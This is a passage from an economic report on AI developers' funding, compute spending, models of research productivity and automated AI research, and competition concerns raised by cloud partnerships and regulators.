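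The study gives little reason to expect the same effect from grants to frontier developers. Anthropic, with its large cash reserve, would probably have paid for most promising research itself. AI companies can also often test an idea more quickly than energy companies can.

How a government buys research also affects how much the companies it funds benefit. Howell and three co-authors studied US Air Force competitions for small companies. When companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need, winning made them more likely to sell to the military and to raise venture capital. Winning a competition for a narrowly specified product had no measurable effect on either.

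### The dispute over a federal guarantee

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was seeking money from banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources. She then spoke of a government "backstop", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) explains that federal guarantees would have let OpenAI and its investors borrow more at lower rates.

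Suppose lenders charge 9 percent on a $100 billion loan to a risky developer, but 5 percent if the government guarantees it. The guarantee saves the developer $4 billion a year in interest. If the developer has a 5 percent chance of defaulting each year and 40 percent of the loan could be recovered after a default, taxpayers take on an expected loss of $3 billion a year. In most years they would pay nothing, but a default would cost them $60 billion.

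Friar retracted the suggestion that evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want" guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). OpenAI's revenue run rate was then $20 billion, about one-seventieth of its planned commitments (Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025)).

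Altman's denial did not cover every kind of support. Dataquest's *Does OpenAI thinks the government need to backstop the future?* reports that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. These would help both OpenAI and its competitors by increasing the supply of chips. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, Altman also suggested that governments could build and own AI infrastructure, provided they kept the profits.

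Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio site later filled much of the role that Friar had proposed for the government. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia's shareholders bear the loss before taxpayers do.

The argument over a public rescue returned in November 2026, when AI companies found it harder to raise money. The chief executive of the neocloud Nebius called some sources of capital "temporarily closed", and CoreWeave's convertible debt from September was trading at 67 cents on the dollar, according to Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom*. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to rule out public rescue money under any circumstances. On the right, Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* also opposed a rescue and reported that President Trump had suggested a federal stake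 in Nvidia.

Other critics argue that a less visible rescue has already begun. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use the term "covert bailout" for help such as looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They apply it to a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November and the House had not yet voted on. They also point to lighter rules for some data-centre debt and a White House proposal to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents.

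These measures could raise developers' profits or lower their costs. But Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer acknowledge that the bill doesn't explicitly promise AI companies taxpayers' money. Faster permits also help companies in no financial trouble. Calling all such support a bailout confuses lowering a company's costs with paying its debts.

### The case for and against public support

Supporters of public computers argue that a country without its own computing capacity depends on decisions made elsewhere. On 20 November 2026, Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for US companies that build data centres abroad, according to *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). If he carried out the threat, countries that rely on those companies could lose planned capacity. Public computers would give them some protection, although most would still need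 imported chips.

Publicly funded computers can serve universities and start-ups that cannot sign the long contracts some commercial suppliers require. A public programme can lend them chips for a few weeks and choose projects by their scientific value.

The economic case for public funding is strongest when research benefits people who did not pay for it. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* examined Energy Department grants to small companies and found that each patent by a recipient led to about three more by others. About 60 percent of these benefits stayed in the United States. A private investor would ignore most of the benefits to others, and even a national government would ignore the roughly 40 percent that went abroad.

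The source of research funding can affect how widely results spread. Howell and her co-authors studied researchers at 22 US universities and found that cuts in federal funding nearly halved their chance of founding a high-tech company. Private funders replaced some of the money but more often kept control of the results. The researchers published less but were twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent.

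Opponents reply that much of the money goes to companies that would have acted anyway. US states and other countries have tried tax credits for wealthy people who invest in start-ups. In the United States, the credits increased the number of these investments by about 18 percent, but Howell and her co-authors found no evidence that they created jobs or new high-tech companies. Investors often claimed the credits for deals they would have made anyway. Tax relief for data centres could have the same weakness, especially when owners already want every chip they can get. Part of any public spending on compute also goes to chip makers, and Nvidia's gross profit is about 75 cents of each dollar it receives.

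Households may also pay through their electricity bills if utilities spread the cost of new power lines across all customers. In September 2026 the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill to protect households from these costs, but the Senate blocked it the next month. Gairola reports in *OpenAI Pledges to Shield American Households From AI Data Center Power Costs* that OpenAI has since promised to pay for the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need. The company has also said that voluntary promises are only a starting point.

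Competition between governments can waste public money even when each acts sensibly. Suppose a data centre would bring $2 billion of benefits to either of two regions, and its owner would build in one of them without any subsidy. Each region gains by outbidding the other until the offers approach $2 billion. The owner then collects nearly all the benefit for a data centre it would have built anyway.

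Support can also be hard to withdraw. A government that owns shares in a developer, or depends on its models, has more to lose if the company fails, and lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to limit the developer's risks. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that federal stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. Still, a stake gives taxpayers part of any gain, unlike a free guarantee, which exposes them only to losses.

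## What more compute and capital do to the pace of research

Money speeds up AI research only after a developer has used it to get chips working and to hire people who know what to run on them. This usually takes more than a year, and a shortage of chips, power, staff or good ideas can delay the process however much money the developer has.

### From a contract to a better model

Suppose a developer orders new capacity in January 2027. If delivery takes 12 to 18 months, as it does for Anthropic's purchases, the chips will be available between January and July 2028. Researchers might spend three months on experiments. The final training run could then take 90 to 165 days, the range that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The model would be ready for testing between July 2028 and March 2029. The developer could start experiments sooner on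 chips it already has, but only by taking them from other research or from customers.

Most of the money from Anthropic's November IPO will affect models released in 2028 or later. Much of the computing capacity Anthropic has already contracted for has yet to arrive. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft's minimum payments begin in November 2026, AMD's first chips are due in 2027, and some TPU capacity will not arrive until 2028 or later.

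Delivery of contracted compute can also fail. Either side can end $34.9 billion of Anthropic's $41.3 billion contract with the neocloud Lambda if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building in time. Power is another obstacle. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, IBTimes UK reports. Local opposition ended at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

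A developer with cash can avoid some of the wait by paying extra for short-term rentals. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Half of that went to short-term capacity, and revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70 in one quarter. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that the company expects it may need even more short-term capacity.

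Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were 329 percent higher than a year earlier, while its headcount grew by about 170 percent to 5,300, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. This spending rose roughly 1.6-fold per employee, partly because prices rose. How much the added compute helps research depends on how much of it researchers get and how well they can use it.

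### How developers divide their compute

The table sets Tom's Hardware's estimates of how Anthropic divided its compute beside Epoch AI's older figures for OpenAI.

| Billions of dollars | Anthropic, January–June 2025 | Anthropic, January–June 2026 | OpenAI, 2024 (historical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 2.33 | 8.95 | 6.8 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 1.8, including any free use |
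| Free access, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Not separated |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 1.20 | At least 5.93 | 5.0 |
| Share for training, research and internal use | At least 51 percent | At least 66 percent | 74 percent |

Anthropic spent two-thirds of its compute bill on uses other than serving customers, even though it had more demand than it could serve. Each dollar it spent serving paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue, so it probably gave up profitable sales to do more research. That makes commercial sense if better models will earn more later, or if customers would leave a developer whose models fell behind.

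OpenAI's 2024 revenue of around $3.7 billion was less than it spent on research and training compute alone, so investors were paying directly for experiments. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.7 billion of revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That would have covered its research compute and left almost $5 billion for staff and other costs. By then, Anthropic needed outside capital more to reserve future computing capacity than to pay for current research.

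The OpenAI figures come from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. OpenAI also spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts, at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion. The figures probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

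Only a small part of research compute goes into the training run that produces a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that run's share of spending at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models the companies never released. Experiments waste more of the chips' time than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix errors, so final runs make up a larger share of the actual computing than of the spending.

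The size of a developer's largest training run is a poor guide to its research effort. GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's spending on research and training compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developers mostly use extra compute to run more experiments, and the effect on progress depends on whether they can make good use of those experiments without more researchers.

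### What ten times the compute does to research

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a production function. A common one for research is

Y = (aK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here Y is research output, K is compute, L is research labour and a is the weight on compute. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 2 means that when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-conscious developer uses about 2 percent more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without the other. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes K<sup>a</sup>L<sup>1−a</sup>.

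If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (a = 0.5), output is also 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and ten times the compute raises output to 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times its starting level.

| Elasticity | Output with 2 times the compute | With 10 times | With 100 times | With 10 times the compute and 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 10 |
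| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 10 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of compute can more than double output while labour stays the same. The elasticity makes little difference when compute doubles, but a very large one when compute grows a hundredfold. It also makes little difference if a developer hires almost as fast as it adds chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier developers' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold a year. With 2.5 times the staff and 3.3 times the compute, output rises 2.8- to 2.9-fold at all three elasticities.

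Giving compute and researchers equal weights is only an assumption. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, ten times the compute multiplies output by 2.5, 4.6 and 6.0 in the three cases, more than with equal weights.

Doubling research output less than doubles the speed of progress, because teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models this by making the speed at which methods improve depend on research output raised to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, 4.3 times the research output improves methods only 2.1 times as fast. The model also allows ideas to become harder to find as methods improve, in which case a developer needs more and more research to maintain the same rate of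 progress.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can substitute for some of the researchers' work.

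Using total research compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. When compute is replaced with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, neither more researchers nor more large experiments add anything without more of the other.

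The same facts can produce both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, pay and staff numbers stay the same, and a company's research compute grows sixfold. This implies an elasticity of about 2.6. But if the company's largest models also take six times as much compute to train, a full-scale experiment costs three times as much, and the company can run the same number of them as before. The number of experiments per researcher is unchanged although each one costs more, so the elasticity is zero.

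| Data used | Elasticity with total compute | Elasticity with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Pay adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. That is true for the experiments version, but in the total compute version, changing how they measure prices lowers the estimate to 0.89. Because this is below 1, it implies mild complements instead of substitutes.

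Whitfill and Wu's data on research compute are weaker still. They had one reported ratio, from OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The size of the ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but it can change quickly. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, OpenAI's final training run shrank while its research spending grew.

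The version with total compute has better data, but it also fails a test. Controlling for the size of training runs changes its answer completely, which should not happen if it described research correctly. The estimates therefore do not settle whether ten times the compute would raise research output less than twofold or more than fourfold.

How much extra compute speeds up research probably depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, a developer can try a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-scale run. Careful researchers can then make up for scarce compute, but not if important effects appear only at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that methods for the main stage of training have improved by about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale.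 Some of the best methods may therefore be useless to a developer without the chips to apply them.

### When AI systems do part of the research

So far labour has meant people, whose number doesn't grow when a developer buys more compute. AI systems that write code and run experiments also supply research labour, and they run on compute. If they could do all of a researcher's work, ten times the compute could provide ten times the experiments and ten times the labour, and research output would rise tenfold even at an elasticity of 0.5.

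Developers have begun to spend this way. OpenAI's median researcher used almost no paid AI coding help in February 2026 but about $600 worth a day by late August, according to an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026). At 250 working days a year, that would come to $150,000 per researcher. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. In its prospectus, according to thezvi, Anthropic makes "closing the loop" (AI that improves AI) central to its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

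Cunningham and colleagues asked whether such feedback could keep progress accelerating even if a developer stopped adding staff and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1.

- The return to research compares how fast methods improve with how fast research effort grows. They estimate that both roughly triple each year, which gives a value of 1.
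- The response of capability to better methods comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that more efficient methods help as much as more compute.
- The response of research to capability is how much one extra point on the index raises research effort. It must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

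They then estimated the size of that last response. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave no benefit at the start of this period, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

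The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff were judging their own productivity. It also covers only labour, which is one input to research. In the production function above, four times the labour with the same compute multiplies output by between 1.6 (at an elasticity of 0.5) and 2.25 (at an elasticity of 2). That is only 3 to 5 percent per point.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention a more recent estimate that methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent figure but still above 3 to 5 percent. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

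The evidence therefore favours the paper's conclusion that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, at least on average since early 2025. That average may hide a recent rise, because newer models help researchers far more than older ones did. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

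A shortage of compute could still stop such an acceleration. If large experiments and labour are complements, many AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI can replace human researchers but leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether this would happen. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate a related limit with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of methods, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10 and methods at 100, capability is 100. Improving methods to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, while doubling compute raises it to 400.

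Outside capital matters most to a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue and investors, and the developer spends the money on more compute to help build the next models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. They expect this loop to work more slowly than one in which AI does research on chips the developer already has, because new capacity takes more than a year to arrive.

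### Spending compared with measured progress

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware count made after their first-quarter results. Meanwhile, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising by about 14 to 16 points a year. The lower figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since September 2024. The higher one comes from comparing OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, with its GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026.

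The latest scores reflect earlier and smaller budgets, because chips that a company orders in 2026 will mostly train models released in 2027 or later. This lag may explain why progress has barely sped up despite a huge increase in spending. If the new spending speeds up progress, the index should not begin to show it until those models are released.

The four companies' spending is also a poor measure of what frontier developers use for research. Annual capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, but Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Frontier developers' compute budgets have grown faster than 77 percent. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Part of these increases goes to higher prices rather than more compute, and compute can also go unused, as when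 OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026.

The index has no natural unit, so a steady rise in points doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in any practical sense. Cunningham and colleagues convert the score into an exponential scale for their calculations, and on that scale the same results show explosive growth. The index also can't measure whether a rise from 150 to 165 is worth more to a scientist or a business than the rise from 135 to 150.

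If a 15-point gain on the index takes a tenfold increase in training compute and efficiency combined, then steady gains require exponential growth in their combined effect. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the long run, which would add 9 to 10.5 points a year. Methods that become three times as efficient each year would add another 7. The total of 16 to 18 points is close to the measured rate, and more than half of it would come directly from larger training runs.

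The match is encouraging but weak evidence. Data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, and the figure of 6.5 points comes from the same index that the calculation is meant to explain. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so some of the 6.5 points may be due to methods rather than compute. If the calculation is roughly right, a developer whose training compute stopped growing would progress at less than half the present speed, and even more slowly if better methods depend on larger experiments.

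Nobody has observed a leading developer with its funding held flat while its rivals' funding grew, so estimates of the effect's size still depend on models like these. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers test it by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra compute for experiments, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. If doubling both would help far more than doubling either one, compute and labour are probably complements, and spending more on chips alone will soon bring smaller gains.

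## What funding does to market position

A developer that can pay for more research gains on its rivals only if they cannot raise as much money or copy the results. Funding can also strengthen its position more directly, by letting it cover costs that smaller companies cannot, secure chips before others can rent them and absorb losses during a price war. But when the money comes from a cloud company that builds its own models, the developer may come to depend on a competitor.

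### Fixed costs and the number of developers

Research and training cost the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a million. Serving costs rise with use, but they have become small relative to sales. Anthropic spent about 88 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about 15 cents a year later. Its serving costs rose 135 percent over that year, Kahn reports, while revenue grew 14-fold. More efficient models and fuller use of its chips probably both helped lower the serving cost per dollar of revenue.

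Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or 36 cents per dollar of revenue. A rival that matched this spending with a tenth of the revenue would spend $3.64 per dollar of revenue, and investors would have to cover the shortfall.

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that such costs could push the industry towards a few large companies, because a developer can spread the cost of one model over many customers and over uses such as coding, translation and answering questions. They describe competition between the leading developers as fierce, but see two dangers. The market could tip, with an early lead attracting so many customers and so much money that nobody can catch up. Companies that control chips or cloud computing could also combine with developers and use their power in one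 market to gain an advantage in another.

How many developers can survive depends on whether their costs grow faster than the market. Suppose the industry earns $120 billion a year from customers after serving and selling costs, and each developer must spend $30 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Four equal developers can break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles, only two can, but if the market also doubles, four can again.

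Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than its costs. Its compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in the year when its revenue rose 14-fold. The barrier that Korinek and Vipra describe therefore became easier to overcome for a company already selling on this scale, but a newcomer still has to spend billions before its first sale. Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from taking sales from rivals, in which case the market as a whole grew more slowly than Anthropic did.

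### Capacity that rivals cannot rent

When one developer reserves a chip, others cannot use it, and new chips take a year or more to arrive. By early 2026, Anthropic had made long-term commitments for 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity, according to Reuters. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) warned in June that the first of the two companies to list would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. Anthropic listed first. OpenAI still raised money that month, but less than the roughly $30 billion it had sought. It is too early to tell how large Anthropic's advantage is, because the capacity this money buys has not yet arrived.

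Companies that own chips sometimes rent them to rivals. SpaceX built data centres for its own models and then rented much of the capacity to Anthropic. At $3 per chip-hour, an owner that left 100,000 chips idle would lose $2.6 billion a year in rent, so withholding them would make financial sense only if holding back a competitor were worth more than that.

### Carrying losses while prices fall

Developers have cut prices steeply. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September. The Chinese developer Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

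The table shows roughly how much more Anthropic would have to sell to make up for a price cut. It uses the company's costs in the first half of 2026, when serving took about 15% of revenue and fees to sales partners about 17%. The fees fall with the price, but the cost of serving a given amount of text does not.

| Price cut | Left from what used to be $1 of sales | Sales volume needed to earn as much as before |
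|---|---|---|
| None | 68 cents | Unchanged |
| 20 percent | 51 cents | 1.3 times |
| 50 percent | 27 cents | 2.6 times |
| 80 percent (fivefold) | About 2 cents | More than 30 times |
| 90 percent | A loss of 7 cents | No volume is enough |

Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90 percent price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. That may be true of customer spending, but unless serving its models also became cheaper, Anthropic would lose money on every sale at that price, and more usage would increase the loss.

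A developer with a large reserve can survive low prices for longer. If Anthropic halved its prices and sold no more than it did in the third quarter of 2026, its income would fall by about $28 billion a year, after savings on partner fees. Its compute contracts would already leave it about $31 billion a year short at that quarter's revenue, so the combined shortfall would use up its reserve of nearly $250 billion in a little over four years. A rival with the same revenue and costs but only $30 billion in reserve would run out in six months. Google and Meta could probably sustain low prices longest, because they also earn money from advertising, while Anthropic gets nearly all of its revenue from AI.

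The price cuts do not prove that anyone was trying to drive rivals out. Serving models has become cheaper, and OpenAI told investors that lower prices on its cheaper models had increased usage and that it could cut prices further, The Straits Times reports. Selling at a loss to remove competitors is also profitable only if the winner can raise prices afterwards, which would be difficult because anyone can download and run open models.

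### Suppliers that also compete

In 2025 Anthropic made 47 percent of its sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales.

Selling through partners may have become more expensive since then. Anthropic's sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft came to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Hindustan Times, its fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If the three cloud companies received all of that, they kept about 35 cents per dollar of sales; at 16 cents, they would have received only $1.25 billion. The $2.7 billion may include payments to other partners, so it is unclear whether the cloud companies raised their rates.

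In return for these fees, Anthropic reaches businesses that already have cloud accounts and gets help from much larger sales teams. But the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could favour their own models.

The prospectus also warns that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". According to NDTV Profit, suppliers that are also rivals could restrict Anthropic's compute or change its price. Existing contracts should limit this risk for capacity Anthropic has already booked, but they do not cover what it will need later. Anthropic could shift work between suppliers, but it says moving would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

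A cloud company that owns part of a developer also stands to lose money by harming it. Suppose a business spends $1 on Claude through Amazon, which keeps 16 cents as its fee. If serving costs 15 cents, Anthropic has 69 cents left, and Amazon's 14.7 percent stake in Anthropic makes its share of that worth 10 cents. Amazon gains 26 cents in total. If the customer used Amazon's own model instead, at the same price and serving cost, Amazon would gain 85 cents.

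If Amazon made Claude harder to buy, and every affected customer either switched to Amazon's model or bought from neither company, Amazon would gain if more than 31 percent of them switched. Without its stake in Anthropic, the threshold would be 19 percent. The investment weakens Amazon's reason to favour its own model but does not remove it. Amazon would also lose rent on the chips Anthropic uses, and some customers might move all their computing to another cloud to keep Claude. Both losses would raise the threshold further.

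### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied these relationships before Anthropic and OpenAI signed most of their current contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over information about three partnerships. By the time the study ended, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on the companies' internal documents up to September 2024.

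The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. One cloud company had said publicly that different teams handled investments and cloud sales, but documents from several companies suggest that the companies saw the two as linked. One company noted that it risked little by building for its partner, because it could use the equipment itself or rent it to others if the partner ran out of money.

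Some partners' discounts on compute were much larger than certain advertised discounts, but the FTC's staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated similar ones. One company wrote in its documents that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way to get enough compute to stay ahead.

The cloud companies also gained information and contractual rights that could help them compete. At least one received weekly data on its partner's revenue. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and one called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. In another case, a developer could not release a new model directly to customers before offering it on its partner's cloud. The FTC removed names and other details from many of these findings, so readers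 often cannot tell which partnership they concern.

Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for model development twice, through its partner and in-house. A partnership could therefore remove a potential competitor. But FTC staff noted that all three cloud companies were developing their own models when the study came out.

The staff identified three possible harms. Other developers might lose access to compute and engineers, partner developers might find it harder to change cloud companies, and cloud companies might exploit confidential information. The staff did not determine whether any of this had happened or whether the partnerships broke the law. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI.

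In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the FTC's study but called the part about possible harms speculation. They argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. Ferguson became chairman a few days later. He was right that the study does not prove harm, but the documents show that cloud companies had the means to disadvantage rivals, which is a good reason to investigate further.

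### What the UK authority decided

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the narrower question of whether UK merger law covered the same partnerships. The law applies only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy and the deal passes a size test.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Why the CMA did not investigate further |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant UK market |
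| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not moved from there to control |

The CMA took 14 months to reach its decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. During that time OpenAI came to rely less on Microsoft for compute, which weakened the case that Microsoft controlled it. The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

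Amazon's partnership with Anthropic escaped review in Britain largely because Anthropic was still small there. Anthropic's worldwide revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, so a similar deal today might meet the size threshold for review.

In July 2025 a CMA inquiry into cloud computing recommended that the authority investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft were powerful enough to need special rules. By October 2026 Amazon's investment in Anthropic had more than doubled, and Google's had grown ninefold.

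### Whether money has secured a lead

In 2025, OpenAI had far more money and customers than Anthropic and nearly three times the revenue, but by autumn 2026 Anthropic was ahead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. OpenAI's larger funding did not keep it ahead, but Anthropic had also raised tens of billions of dollars, so its rise does not show that a poorly funded company could have done the same.

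The lead among the paid models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has also changed often, according to Yeni Şafak. thezvi judged that Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality in the third quarter of 2026 and regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5. That is one commentator's opinion, but Anthropic's slower growth that quarter is consistent with it.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed models. If a developer releases a new model every six months and open models take four months to match it, customers can switch to an equally good open model for the last two months. The developer then has to release new models faster, charge less or offer something besides quality. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a developer that stopped paying for new models could lose its customers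 quickly.

Rivals can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation. If so, Anthropic earned money from customers who were helping its competitors catch up.

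Similar test scores do not make models equally valuable to customers. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Its customers must have paid at least about twice as much as users of open models for the same amount of text. Many Vercel users evidently thought Claude was worth the extra money, though they may differ from other businesses.

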